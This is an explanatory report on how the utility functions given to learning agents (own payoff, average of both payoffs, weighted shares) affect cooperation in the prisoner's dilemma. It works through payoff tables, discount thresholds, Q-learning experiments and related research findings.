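# Utility functions for learning agents in the prisoner's dilemma, and when they make cooperation worthwhile

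## The prisoner's dilemma, payoffs and utilities

The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. A player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn less if they both defect than if they both cooperate. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied the game in early 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, where they had two colleagues play it 100 times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story about prisoners, and the name first appeared in print in 1957, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry.

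In that story a prosecutor holds two robbers in separate cells and makes both the same offer. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can convict them only on minor firearms charges. Staying silent is cooperation and confessing is defection. Each robber is better off confessing whatever the other does, but both are better off if they both stay silent than if they both confess.

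Researchers in artificial intelligence use the same game to study learning agents, which are programs that adjust their behaviour based on the rewards they receive, without being told the best action. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a thesis on such agents, argues that this matters in practice because learning agents will increasingly face such situations with one another and with people, and a conflict between them could escalate in safety-critical systems. An agent's designer has to decide what number it maximises. The obvious choice is the agent's own payoff, but the designer could also pick the average of both players' payoffs or the smaller of the two, and this decision can change which action is best.

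### The payoff table

In each round, a player who defects against a cooperator earns T (the "temptation"), and the cooperator earns S (the "sucker's payoff"). If both cooperate, each earns R (the "reward"), and if both defect, each earns P (the "punishment"). The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. The running example uses T = 5, R = 4, P = 2 and S = 1. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff, and the second is the column player's.

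| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the column player (Column) cooperates, the row player (Row) gets 4 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 1 for cooperating and 2 for defecting. A *best reply* is the action that gives a player the most against a given action by the other player. Defection is Row's best reply to both of Column's actions, which makes it a *dominant action*. If Column cooperates with probability p, Row earns 1 + 3p on average by cooperating and 2 + 3p by defecting, so defecting earns 1 more on average whatever the value of p. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this argument doesn't require Row to know Column's payoffs.

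A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of actions from which neither player can gain by switching alone. If both players cooperate, either can gain 1 by defecting. If only one cooperates, that player can gain 1 by defecting. If both defect, a player who switches alone drops from 2 to 1. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, and it gives each player half the payoff of mutual cooperation.

T > R makes defection the best reply to a cooperator, P > S makes it the best reply to a defector, and R > P means that both players do worse under mutual defection than under mutual cooperation. If the payoff for exploiting a cooperator were 3 instead of 5, with the other numbers unchanged, T > R would no longer hold. Cooperation would then be the best reply to cooperation (4 against 3), while defection would still be the best reply to defection (2 against 1). This is a *coordination game*, in which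 each player does best by matching the other and both matching pairs are equilibria. Neither action is dominant, so a player's best choice depends on what the partner is likely to do. With these numbers, cooperating has the higher expected payoff when the partner cooperates more than half the time. The textbook case is the stag hunt, in which two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but a hunter who tries it alone does worst of all.

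Many authors add a fourth inequality to the definition, 2R > T + S. It rules out games in which two players could earn more by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating every time. In the running example, 2R is 8 and T + S is 6, so players who alternate between 5 and 1 average 3 a round, against 4 for steady cooperation. If T is raised to 8, the first three inequalities still hold, but alternating now averages 4.5 a round. Players who could not arrange turns could also do slightly better than steady cooperation if each defected at random one time in six, which would average about 4.08. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names the condition after Rapoport, Chammah and Axelrod, who used it, and states it in a form that also allows equality. The condition matters later because it determines whether an agent that maximises the average of both payoffs should cooperate with a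 cooperator.

### What the game pays and what the agent maximises

The numbers in the table are *payoffs*, which the game assigns to each player regardless of what the agent is designed to maximise. An agent's *utility* is the number it is built or trained to maximise, and the designer computes it from one or both payoffs. For example, when an agent defects against a cooperator, the agent's payoff is 5 and the cooperator's is 1. The agent's utility is then 5 if it counts only its own payoff, 3 if its utility is average-based, and 1 if its utility is minimum-based.

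A prompt for a language model can define payoffs and utilities separately. In *Psychologically Enhanced AI Agents* (2025), the instructions for a repeated prisoner's dilemma first list the points: 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and, when only one player defects, 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator. A separate note then states that the model's goal is "to get the highest possible reward for yourself" and that fairness and cooperation are not its goal. An experimenter could rewrite the note without changing the points.

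An agent whose utility includes the other player's payoff is still maximising its own utility. *Mutual support in games* gives the example of two spouses who each choose the other's favourite music. Both maximise their individual utilities, as standard theory requires, and those utilities are altruistic.

To take the average or minimum of two players' payoffs, the designer must assume that both are on a common scale. The plain dilemma doesn't require this assumption, because the ordering T > R > P > S ranks outcomes for each player separately, so nobody has to compare one player's 4 with the other's. The assumption is easy to accept when the payoffs are points or money, but if they are goods of different kinds, the designer first has to invent an exchange rate.

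### How a learning agent works

The simplest learning agent starts with no knowledge of the payoff table. It acts, receives a number called the reward, and shifts towards actions that have brought more reward. One common design keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action. If the estimate for defecting is 3 and a round of defection brings a reward of 5, an agent with a learning rate of 0.1 moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards the new reward, to 3.2. The agent usually takes the action with the higher estimate, but in perhaps one round in twenty it picks at random. This is called exploration, and it is needed because an agent that never tried the other action would never find out what reward it brings. The rule by which the agent picks its actions is its *policy*. The designer sets the agent's utility through the reward, so the same learning program becomes a selfish agent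 or an averaging one depending on which number it receives after each round.

If the partner's behaviour stays fixed, the learner faces a two-armed bandit, a choice between two slot machines with unknown payouts. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) uses this reduction to explain dominance. In the running example, if the partner always cooperates, cooperating yields 4 and defecting yields 5. If the partner always defects, cooperating yields 1 and defecting yields 2. Defection is better in both cases, so an agent rewarded with its own payoff can learn to defect without any model of its partner, at least while neither player responds to earlier rounds. In the coordination game, the better action depends on which action the partner takes. If the partner is also learning, its behaviour changes, and Garrido-Merchán notes that the reduction to a one-agent problem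 then fails. Two learners in a coordination game can settle on either equilibrium.

### Whether a caring agent is still in the dilemma

An obvious objection is that if the designer makes an agent care about the other player's payoff and the agent then cooperates, it has not solved the prisoner's dilemma, because it is playing an easier game.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, made a version of this complaint about how the game is taught. He argued that students are asked to pretend to be wholly selfish and can't. Someone who feels for a confederate facing three years in prison ranks mutual cooperation above getting away with betrayal, so for that person T > R fails even if the prison terms satisfy it. To create a real dilemma, he imagined playing against a machine that values only paperclips, whose gains we don't care about. Humanity and the machine compete for a substance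 that can cure a fatal disease or make paperclips. Mutual cooperation saves two billion people and yields two paperclips, while mutual defection saves one billion and yields one. If only humanity defects, three billion people are saved and the machine gets no paperclips; if only the machine defects, no one is saved and it gets three. Most people will rank exploiting the machine above cooperating with it and feel no guilt, so the theory's prediction applies to them, and both sides defect and end up worse off than if both had cooperated.

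Game theorists hold a stricter version of this point. In the comments under the essay, the economist Robin Hanson replied that a player's numbers in the table should already reflect all of that player's concerns, including any concern for the other player. "Payoff" in this literature therefore means what this report calls utility. The economist Ken Binmore made the point a rule of method, which *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory* (Lehtinen, 2011) describes. The rule separates modelling a game, which means fixing the players' options, information and payoffs, from analysing it, which means working out what they will do given those payoffs. Sympathy must be included at the modelling stage and cannot be added later to justify cooperation. *Why all the fuss?* (Binmore, 2015) calls the analysis "trivial" once the payoffs are fixed. Players defect, and if someone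 cooperates, the payoffs were specified wrongly.

Philosophers dispute Binmore's view that the payoffs record what a player would choose. Hausman (2015), in *Taking the Prisoner's Dilemma seriously*, argues that preferences cannot be defined by behaviour, since player 1 is assumed to prefer the outcomes in which player 2 cooperates but never gets to choose those outcomes. Lehtinen adds that play in a game reveals at most the outcomes players actually reach. But he accepts that players with these payoffs should defect, and that if someone cooperates, the prisoner's dilemma did not completely describe their situation.

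The objection proves less than it might seem to about agents that care only somewhat about each other. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay worked backwards from a table of utilities to the payoffs that could produce it, assuming that each player's utility is a weighted sum of both payoffs. The same method can be applied to the running example. Two agents that weigh their own payoff twice as heavily as the other's will have utilities of 5, 4, 2 and 1 if the game pays 9 to a lone defector and −3 to the player it exploits, and still pays each player 4 for mutual cooperation and 2 for mutual defection. These agents care about each other but are still in a prisoner's dilemma, because the temptation to defect is large enough. The objection is right about agents that weigh both payoffs equally, because both agents then have the same utility in every outcome, and no payoffs can make one prefer an outcome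 that the other dreads.

The best reply to this objection is to accept it and point out that the designer is doing the modelling. Human players' utilities have to be inferred, which is hard. Binmore (2006), in *Why do people cooperate?*, reports that somewhat more than half of subjects cooperate the first time they play for money in a laboratory. He doubts that this reveals any utility function, and thinks they are following habits from everyday life, which most drop with experience. The designer of an artificial agent chooses its utilities and doesn't have to infer them. The open question is which game the agent should face, given that the actual payoffs will still be T, R, P and S.

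*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026), which models people who send AI agents to play for them, separates material payoffs from utilities. The material payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, but some of the people are conditional cooperators, who get an extra value b from mutual cooperation, large enough that R + b > T. In the running example, this holds for any b above 1. With b = 2 and the other entries unchanged, mutual cooperation is worth 6 to such a player and exploiting a cooperator is worth 5, so the player faces a coordination game. The model also includes an AI that can only cooperate, which removes the option to defect without changing the utilities.

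A trained system may not pursue the utility function written for it. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026) describes one view in which an AI system's preferences are whatever training has reinforced, and another in which preferences are only a useful way to summarise its behaviour. The distinction hardly matters for a small program that compares two running estimates, because the reward is a line in its code, but it matters more for a language model that gets its goal from a prompt.

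The designer also controls only one of the two agents. An exploited agent still receives a payoff of 1, whatever utility its designer assigned to that outcome, and its partner may be designed to maximize only its own payoff. If the conditional cooperator with b = 2 plays such a partner, the partner defects because defection is still its dominant strategy. The conditional cooperator's best reply is also to defect, so each player gets a payoff of 2.

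## Agents that count only their own payoff

In the simplest design, an agent's utility equals its own payoff. Defection is then its dominant action in a single round, but two such agents can still end up cooperating if they play repeatedly. Whether they do depends on how much they value later rounds, what they remember and how they learn.

### When repetition makes cooperation worthwhile

Suppose the same two players play repeatedly, with no fixed end. A *discount factor* δ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a payoff in the next round counts compared with the same payoff now. With δ = 0.5, a payoff of 4 in the next round is worth 2 now, and a payoff of 4 in the round after that is worth 1. δ can also be the chance that another round follows, which is how laboratory experiments usually implement it. Other ways of adding up payoffs, such as long-run averages, come later.

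It matters that the game has no known last round. If both players know that round 100 is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it. Nothing they do in round 99 can then affect round 100, so they have no reason to cooperate in round 99 either, and the same reasoning runs back to round 1. Fatima, Jennings and Wooldridge (2024) note in *Learning to Resolve Social Dilemmas* that theory predicts defection in every round of such a game when the players have complete information.

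Now let the partner follow *grim trigger*: it cooperates until someone defects and then defects for ever. A player who always cooperates with this partner gets R in every round, which is worth R + δR + δ²R + …, or R/(1 − δ). A player who defects gets T once and after that can do no better than P in each round. Cooperation is at least as good when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying through by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and solving for δ gives

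δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

In the running example the threshold is (5 − 4)/(5 − 2), or 1/3. With δ = 0.5, cooperating for ever is worth 8 and defecting is worth 5 + 2 = 7. With δ = 0.2, cooperating is worth 5 and defecting is worth 5.5. Waiting a few rounds before defecting doesn't change the comparison, because the player faces the same choice in each round.

The threat is also credible, because once both players have switched to permanent defection, neither can gain by cooperating alone. Two players who follow grim trigger are therefore in equilibrium whenever δ is at or above the threshold.

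Permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium, however patient the players are. Against a partner who will always defect, cooperating for a round lowers a player's payoff by 1 and brings no later gain. According to the *folk theorem*, if players are patient enough, any pair of average payoffs that the game can produce is an equilibrium outcome, provided each player gets more than its security level, the most it can guarantee itself whatever the other does. Here that level is 2, which a player can guarantee by always defecting. Steady cooperation, which gives each player 4, qualifies. So does an arrangement in which one player always cooperates and the other defects every second round, for averages of 2.5 and 4.5. Fatima and colleagues point out that classical game theory doesn't predict which of these equilibria will arise.

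The threshold does not depend on the payoff S, but S matters to a player who is unsure about the partner. Suppose the partner follows grim trigger with probability p and otherwise always defects. Opening with cooperation loses P − S = 1 against the defector. Against grim trigger, it gains 8 − 7 = 1 when δ = 0.5, so p must be at least 1/2 for cooperation to be worthwhile. When δ = 0.9, the gain rises to 40 − 23 = 17, and p need only be 1/18. Experimental economists use this minimum p to predict where people will cooperate, and it predicts better than the threshold alone because it includes the risk of being exploited.

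### Q-learning

These calculations assume a player who knows the payoffs and has some idea of the partner's strategy. A learning agent starts with neither. Most of the experiments with self-interested learners use *Q-learning*, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. The agent keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for each action a in each situation s, or *state*. The number estimates the total discounted utility of taking that action now and the best available actions afterwards. After every round the agent changes one entry:

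new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [r + δ × the highest Q in the next state].

Here r is the utility the agent has just received and α is the learning rate. If δ is 0, the rule reduces to the running estimate of reward described earlier.

An agent that remembers one round has four states, one for each combination of the two players' last actions, and eight entries, one for each action in each state. In an example with α = 0.1 and δ = 0.5, both players cooperated in the last round, and the agent's entry for defecting in that state is 8. The agent defects, the partner cooperates, and the agent receives 5. The highest entry in the next state is 4, the value of permanent mutual defection. The update moves the old entry towards 5 + 0.5 × 4 = 7, so the new entry is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 7 = 7.9. If this happens often enough, the entry approaches 7, and the agent has learned from experience what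 the discount calculation shows, that defecting is worth less than the 8 from steady cooperation.

An agent without memory has a single state, with one entry for each of its two actions. The next state is the same whatever it does, so the future term adds the same amount to both entries and only the immediate payoff separates them. Defection therefore has the higher value against any partner that doesn't change its behaviour. A partner that also has no memory can't punish the agent for defecting. *Evolving Subjective Utilities* (Moriyama, Kurihara and Numao, 2011) reports that Tuomas Sandholm and Robert Crites tested such pairs in 1996 and found no mutual cooperation.

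Defection is only a tendency, though, because the partner's behaviour isn't fixed when both agents are learning. In *Reinforcement Learning in a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Dolgopolov (2021) proved that a wide class of memoryless learners always settles on mutual cooperation or mutual defection, depending on the learning rate and the payoffs. The peer-reviewed version (Dolgopolov, 2024) describes this as the outcome in the limit where players stop experimenting after exploring enough.

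Mutual cooperation can last in this setting because an agent's estimate of the payoff from defecting can be out of date. A cooperating agent receives 4. Its estimate for defecting may still be near 2, left over from rounds in which its partner also defected, and it won't learn that defecting now yields 5 unless it tries defecting again. An experiment on pricing algorithms by John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes supports this explanation. When the algorithms also updated their estimates for actions they had not taken, prices moved quickly to the one-round equilibrium.

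### Learners that remember the last round

Agents that remember one round can punish defection. *Win-stay, lose-shift* often appears among their strategies. It cooperates if both players did the same thing last round and defects otherwise. After a single defection, two players using it both defect once and then return to cooperation. A defector therefore gets T and then P instead of R twice, so it gains nothing by defecting if δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − P). In the running example this threshold is 1/2, higher than the 1/3 for grim trigger because the punishment lasts only one round.

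Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) proved in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that Q-learners can move from permanent defection to this strategy. Their learners play against copies of themselves and share one Q-table, so both always switch together. They also start with optimistic estimates, higher than their experience will support.

With δ = 0.6 and the running payoffs, permanent mutual defection is worth 5 and permanent cooperation is worth 10. As the agents defect, their estimate for defecting after mutual defection falls towards 5. If their estimate for cooperating in that state began at 6, they eventually switch to cooperating there. They still defect after mutual cooperation, so for a while they alternate between the two outcomes. Their estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation then falls towards about 6.9, the value of the alternating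 pattern. If their estimate for cooperating in that state began at 8, the estimate for defecting drops below it and they start to cooperate there too, which makes their strategy win-stay, lose-shift. Bertrand and colleagues extended the proof to learners that explore a little, and saw similar behaviour in learners that use neural networks instead of a table.

*On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Schaefer, 2022) reports an early large simulation study of paired Q-learners, each with its own table and one round of memory. It covered 150,000 combinations of payoffs, discount factors and learning settings, with 100 games of a million rounds for each. The learners mostly defected in a large region of these combinations, even though the discount factor was above the grim-trigger threshold in every game.

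Schaefer found that cooperation began where the payoffs favoured grim trigger strongly enough over permanent defection. How strongly they favour it depends on S as well as on the payoffs in the threshold. His exact boundary included a correction for the learning rate, which he fitted to the simulations rather than derived. His definition of cooperation was also generous, since it counted pairs that alternated between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

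*Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026), a discussion paper, compares Q-learners with people in twelve versions of the game. The versions combine three values of R with four discount factors, and all use T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12. In each version, the researchers trained 1,000 pairs of learners until their strategies stopped changing or they reached a billion rounds, then measured cooperation over 1,000 more rounds. The learners remembered one round and explored less as training went on. The human data came from earlier laboratory studies, except for four versions those studies had not covered, which the researchers ran with 240 participants. The table gives the percentage of choices that were cooperative, with learners first and people second. The last row gives the grim-trigger threshold for each R.

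| Discount factor | R = 32 | R = 40 | R = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 / 8 | 0 / 21 | 3 / 45 |
| 0.75 | 0 / 19 | under 1 / 60 | 31 / 68 |
| 0.90 | 9 / 36 | 39 / 80 | 66 / 89 |
| 0.95 | 38 / 52 | 55 / 83 | 60 / 88 |
| Threshold | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.08 |

People cooperated more than the Q-learners in all twelve versions of the game, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. The gap was widest at R = 40 and δ = 0.75, where people cooperated in 60% of their choices and the Q-learners almost never did. That discount factor is well above the threshold, so meeting the threshold isn't enough to make a Q-learner cooperate. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning, because the programs are built to count only their own payoff and the people may not. People also started cooperating after only a few games, while the programs needed a very large number of rounds.

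At R = 48, the learners cooperated less when the discount factor δ rose from 0.90 to 0.95, because the share using a strategy of cooperating only after mutual defection rose from 56% to 64%. Two such learners alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, as in the middle stage of the proof by Bertrand and colleagues, and never progress beyond that stage. The strategy isn't an equilibrium, because a player could defect when the other cooperates and get 50 instead of 48.

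More exploration helped in some games and hurt in others. Kasberger and colleagues raised the expected number of random tries per table entry from 20 to 1,000. With δ = 0.95, cooperation rose from 55% to about 85% at R = 40 and from 60% to about 91% at R = 48, slightly above the human rates. At R = 32 it fell from 38% to about 8%, and 92% of the learners always defected. Kasberger and colleagues find this notable because they take win-stay, lose-shift to be an equilibrium in that game. Under the condition above it is not an equilibrium, because (50 − 32)/(32 − 25) is more than 2 and no discount factor is that high. Learners that explored thoroughly could therefore gain by abandoning the strategy.

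Results conflict on whether a low learning rate helps cooperation. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which two Q-learners cooperated most when the learning rate was low and the discount factor high. In the Düsseldorf experiments, about 70% of learners always defected at the lowest learning rate, 0.05, even in games that favoured cooperation, compared with about 20% at higher rates. The exploration schedules may explain the difference. The Q-learners in the first study kept exploring 1% of the time, while the Düsseldorf learners gradually stopped exploring, and a slow learner may not have corrected its estimates by then.

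Changing partners made cooperation much harder. When Kasberger and colleagues put ten learners in a group and rematched them after each repeated game, cooperation stayed below 10% except at the highest discount factor with R = 40 or 48. The cooperation that remained relied mostly on grim trigger, a strategy that learners with a fixed partner hardly ever adopted. All these programs treat the partner as part of their environment, so learners that anticipate each other's learning are a separate case.

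### Stretching the utility without reordering it

A designer can also change the numbers an agent receives while still counting only its own payoff. Giving it 100, 99, 1 and 0 for payoffs of 5, 4, 2 and 1 keeps the outcomes in the same order, so defection is still dominant in a single round. But a Q-learner averages over rounds, so the sizes of the gaps between the numbers affect what it learns.

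The clearest case is a pair of memoryless learners that have been defecting for a long time. Each one's estimate for defecting has settled at P/(1 − δ), which equals P + δP/(1 − δ). Its estimate for cooperating is S + δP/(1 − δ), from times when it tried cooperation and the partner defected. Now both happen to explore cooperation in the same round and receive R. The update rule gives a new estimate for cooperating of

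(1 − α)S + αR + δP/(1 − δ).

The last term also appears in the estimate for defecting, so it cancels. Cooperation becomes at least as attractive as defection after this one lucky round if

αR + (1 − α)S ≥ P.

Koichi Moriyama published this condition in 2009. In the running example, it requires α ≥ 1/3, which matches the discount threshold only by a coincidence of these payoffs. With δ = 0, the estimates start at 2 for defecting and 1 for cooperating. A learner with α = 0.1 raises its estimate for cooperating to 1.3 and goes back to defecting, but a learner with α = 0.4 raises it to 2.2 and cooperates again.

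Moriyama's *utility-based Q-learning* adds a bonus of [P − αR − (1 − α)S]/α to the agent's utility after mutual cooperation, which is just enough to satisfy the condition. With α = 0.1 the bonus is 7, which raises the utility of mutual cooperation to 11. This is more than the 5 for exploiting a cooperator, so the agent is no longer in a prisoner's dilemma. With α = 0.3 the bonus is 1/3. Mutual cooperation is then worth about 4.33, and defection remains dominant in a single round.

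Moriyama and colleagues later tested whether such utilities could arise without a designer choosing them. They used a genetic algorithm to evolve the function that turned each agent's own payoff into its utility. The algorithm copied the more successful agents with small random changes, measuring success by actual payoffs rather than evolved utilities. One hundred memoryless Q-learners played each other over 10,000 generations, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a learning rate of 0.25.

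Mutual cooperation became established in 83 of 100 runs. The most successful agent at the end valued mutual cooperation above exploiting a cooperator in only five of those runs. In one run the best agent's utilities, in the usual order, were about 15.6, 15.1, −7.8 and −10. These utilities still form a prisoner's dilemma, yet the agent earned an average payoff of 2.95, compared with 3 for steady cooperation. The original payoffs fail Moriyama's condition at this learning rate, since 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 0 is 0.75, which is less than 1. The evolved utilities meet it, since the same calculation gives about −3.7, which is greater than −7.8. But most agents in most runs met the condition whether or not cooperation had become established, so it can't be sufficient.

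It leaves out T, the payoff for defecting against a cooperator. Suppose a learner with α = 0.4 and δ = 0 has begun to cooperate, and its estimates are 4 for cooperating and 2 for defecting. Each time it explores defection against a cooperator, it receives T = 5, and its estimate for defecting rises to 3.2, then 3.92, then 4.35. After the third try it prefers to defect, and the exploited partner soon defects too. The estimate for defecting then has to fall before another lucky round can restart cooperation.

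Moriyama, Kurihara and Numao (2014), in *Cooperation-Eliciting Prisoner's Dilemma Payoffs for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, added this effect to the condition. If one exploitation interrupts long mutual defection and l further rounds of mutual defection follow, a joint try at cooperation succeeds when

αR + (1 − α)S ≥ P + α(1 − αδ)(1 − α + αδ)^l (T − P).

The new term on the right is the remaining memory of exploitation. With the running payoffs, the learner with α = 0.4 and δ = 0 must first go through at least four rounds of mutual defection. In general, payoffs favor cooperation when T is close to R, P is close to S, and the gap between the two pairs is wide.

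They tested this with T = 100, P = 1, S = 0 and four values of R, using memoryless learners with α = 0.25 and δ = 0 that acted at random 10% of the time. Mutual cooperation occurred in 1.1% of rounds at R = 10, 10.5% at R = 50, 67.6% at R = 90 and 73.4% at R = 99. All four values keep the order T > R > P > S, but only 90 and 99 also satisfy the extra condition for a full prisoner's dilemma, 2R > T + S. At those two values, the memoryless, self-interested learners cooperated most of the time.

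Multiplying all four utilities by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change either condition. The conditions change only if the gaps between the utilities change by different proportions. With utilities of 100, 99, 1 and 0, for example, the learning rate needed for the simpler condition and the grim-trigger threshold both fall from 1/3 to about 0.01.

The drawback is a slower response to exploitation. Suppose a memoryless learner with α = 0.1 and δ = 0 has been cooperating steadily, its estimate for defecting equals the utility of mutual defection, and its partner starts to defect every time. With utilities of 5, 4, 2 and 1, the learner switches to defection after 11 rounds. With the stretched utilities it takes 44 rounds, and in each of them it receives a game payoff of 1 when defecting would have earned 2.

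## Agents that maximise the average of both payoffs

An agent that maximises the average of both payoffs has a reason to cooperate even in a single round, whereas an agent that counts only its own payoff cooperates, if at all, because of later rounds or the way it learns. To the averaging agent, an outcome that pays 5 and 1 is worth 3, whichever player gets the 5. When both players use this utility, each outcome is worth the same to both, so the payoff table needs only one number per cell.

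| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 4 | 3 |
| Row defects | 3 | 2 |

Row now does better by cooperating whether Column cooperates (4 against 3) or defects (3 against 2). If Column cooperates with probability p, cooperating gives Row 3 + p on average and defecting gives 2 + p. Cooperation is therefore dominant by a margin of 1, the same margin by which defection was dominant for the selfish agent.

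In this game, a player who switches from defection to cooperation loses 1 and gives the other player 3, whatever the other player does. A selfish agent counts only the loss, but an averaging agent counts half of each change, so cooperating raises its utility by 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. This gain doesn't depend on the partner's utility function or the discount factor, so the agent cooperates even in a round it knows is the last. It also cooperates with a partner that always defects, in which case the partner earns 5 a round and the agent earns 1.

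A memoryless learner can discover this by itself. While its partner defects, its estimate for defecting settles at 2, and each time it explores by cooperating, its estimate for cooperating moves towards 3. Learning to cooperate was harder for the self-interested learners that Moriyama and colleagues studied, because neither gained from cooperating unless both tried it in the same round.

### Two conditions on the payoffs

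The ordering T > R > P > S doesn't guarantee this result. An averaging agent gets R from mutual cooperation, (T + S)/2 when exactly one player defects, and P from mutual defection. Cooperation is its best reply to a cooperator when

R > (T + S)/2,

and its best reply to a defector when

(T + S)/2 > P.

In the running example (T + S)/2 is 3, which lies between R = 4 and P = 2, so both conditions hold. Many authors add the first, 2R > T + S, to the definition of the prisoner's dilemma. The second, T + S > 2P, isn't part of the usual definition. Since R > P, at least one of the two must hold, so defection is never the dominant action for an agent that maximises the average.

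Raising T to 8 breaks the first condition, because a lone defection then averages 4.5, more than the 4 from mutual cooperation. Both averaging agents now get the highest utility when exactly one of them defects, including the one that receives a payoff of 1. Either agent defecting alone is an equilibrium, but two identical agents that can't communicate have no way to choose which of them defects. Both agents defecting at random one time in six, as in the earlier example with these payoffs, is also an equilibrium, but it gives both of them lower utility.

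Raising P to 3.5, with T back at 5, breaks the second condition. The average payoff is now 4 for mutual cooperation, 3 when only one agent defects and 3.5 for mutual defection. Cooperation is still the best reply to cooperation, but defection is now the best reply to defection, so mutual defection becomes a second equilibrium. If the partner cooperates with probability p, cooperating gives 3 + p and defecting gives 3.5 − 0.5p, so cooperating is better only if p is above 1/3. These payoffs satisfy even the strictest definition of the prisoner's dilemma, which includes 2R > T + S. Yet two averaging learners that start out defecting can keep defecting, because an agent that tries cooperating gets 3 instead of 3.5.

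### How selfish an agent can remain

Averaging gives both payoffs equal weight, which is more concern for the other player than the running example requires. Suppose instead that the agent gives its own payoff a *retained share* s and the other player's payoff the rest:

utility = s × own payoff + (1 − s) × other player's payoff.

With s = 1 the agent is selfish, with s = 1/2 it averages, and with s = 0 it cares only about the other player. Mutual cooperation is still worth R and mutual defection P, since both players get the same payoff there. Defecting against a cooperator is worth sT + (1 − s)S. Cooperation is the better reply to a cooperator if R is greater than that, which rearranges to

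s < (R − S)/(T − S).

Cooperating with a defector is worth sS + (1 − s)T, and this is greater than P if

s < (T − P)/(T − S).

Cooperation is dominant when s is below both limits, which are both 3/4 in the running example. At s = 0.6, a lone defector's utility is 3.4 and a lone cooperator's is 2.6, so cooperating raises the agent's utility by 0.6 whatever its partner does. At s = 3/4, those utilities are 4 and 2, and the agent is indifferent between cooperating and defecting, again whatever its partner does.

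The two limits are equal here only because T − R equals P − S. The table shows that they differ for the two broken examples and for the set 5, 3, 1, 0, which is common in the literature.

| T, R, P, S | Limit on s against a cooperator | Limit on s against a defector | Averaging agents (s = 1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 4, 2, 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | always cooperate |
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | always cooperate |
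| 8, 4, 2, 1 | 0.43 | 0.86 | want exactly one defector |
| 5, 4, 3.5, 1 | 0.75 | 0.38 | want to match each other |

An agent whose share lies between the two limits has no dominant action. If the limit against a cooperator is lower, the agent defects against cooperators and cooperates with defectors. If the limit against a defector is lower, it copies what it expects its partner to do. Both limits are always above zero, since R > S and T > P, so a purely altruistic agent cooperates in every prisoner's dilemma. This can leave the pair worse off on average. With T = 8, two such agents get 4 each, but they would average 4.5 if one of them defected.

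The limits also explain why, in an example at the start of the report, two agents that weighed their own payoff twice as heavily as the other's were still in a dilemma. The payoffs in that game were 9, 4, 2 and −3, so both limits are 7/12, and the agents' retained share of 2/3 is above that. In the running example, the same agents would cooperate.

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) define the *self-interest level* of a game as the largest share of their own payoffs that players can keep while cooperation becomes dominant. A high level means that the players need to care only a little about each other. Their prisoner's dilemma pays one less than the running example in every cell, which doesn't change the level, so they also get 3/4. Their definition of a social dilemma requires each switch from defection to cooperation to raise the total payoff, whatever the others do. For two players, this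 is equivalent to the two conditions above, so it excludes the games with T = 8 and P = 3.5. It also ensures that averaging makes cooperation dominant in every game they consider, which leaves the question of how much less weight players can give to each other's payoffs.

They use the share differently, however. In their scheme, which they call reward exchange, self-interested players sign a binding contract to hand over part of what they earn. The arithmetic is the same as for an agent with a retained share, but part of each payoff is actually transferred. At s = 3/4, a lone defector who earns 5 passes on 1.25 and receives 0.25, and the player it exploited ends the round with 2. If a designer only writes the share into an agent's utility, the exploited agent's payoff is still 1. The contract must be enforceable and requires a currency that all players value equally. An agent's designer doesn't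 need enforcement but still has to assume a common scale for the payoffs.

In a game like the one with T = 8, unequal shares can settle who should defect, while equal shares cannot. If one agent is selfish and the other's share is below 3/7, defection is dominant for the first and cooperation for the second, so the pair reliably reaches the average of 4.5. Willis and colleagues work through a three-player case in which the total is highest when exactly one player defects. With equal shares of 3/5, all three such outcomes are equilibria, and the players still have to guess which one to aim for. Unequal transfers can make one of these outcomes dominant, but the players must first agree on who gets to defect.

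### The selfishness level and larger groups

An older measure starts from the same idea and asks for less. Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, add a multiple α of the total payoff to each player's own payoff. The *selfishness level* is the smallest α at which some outcome with the highest possible total is a Nash equilibrium. When 2R > T + S, that outcome is mutual cooperation. A cooperator then has utility R + 2αR, and switching to defection would give it T + α(T + S), so it stays if

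α ≥ (T − R)/(2R − T − S).

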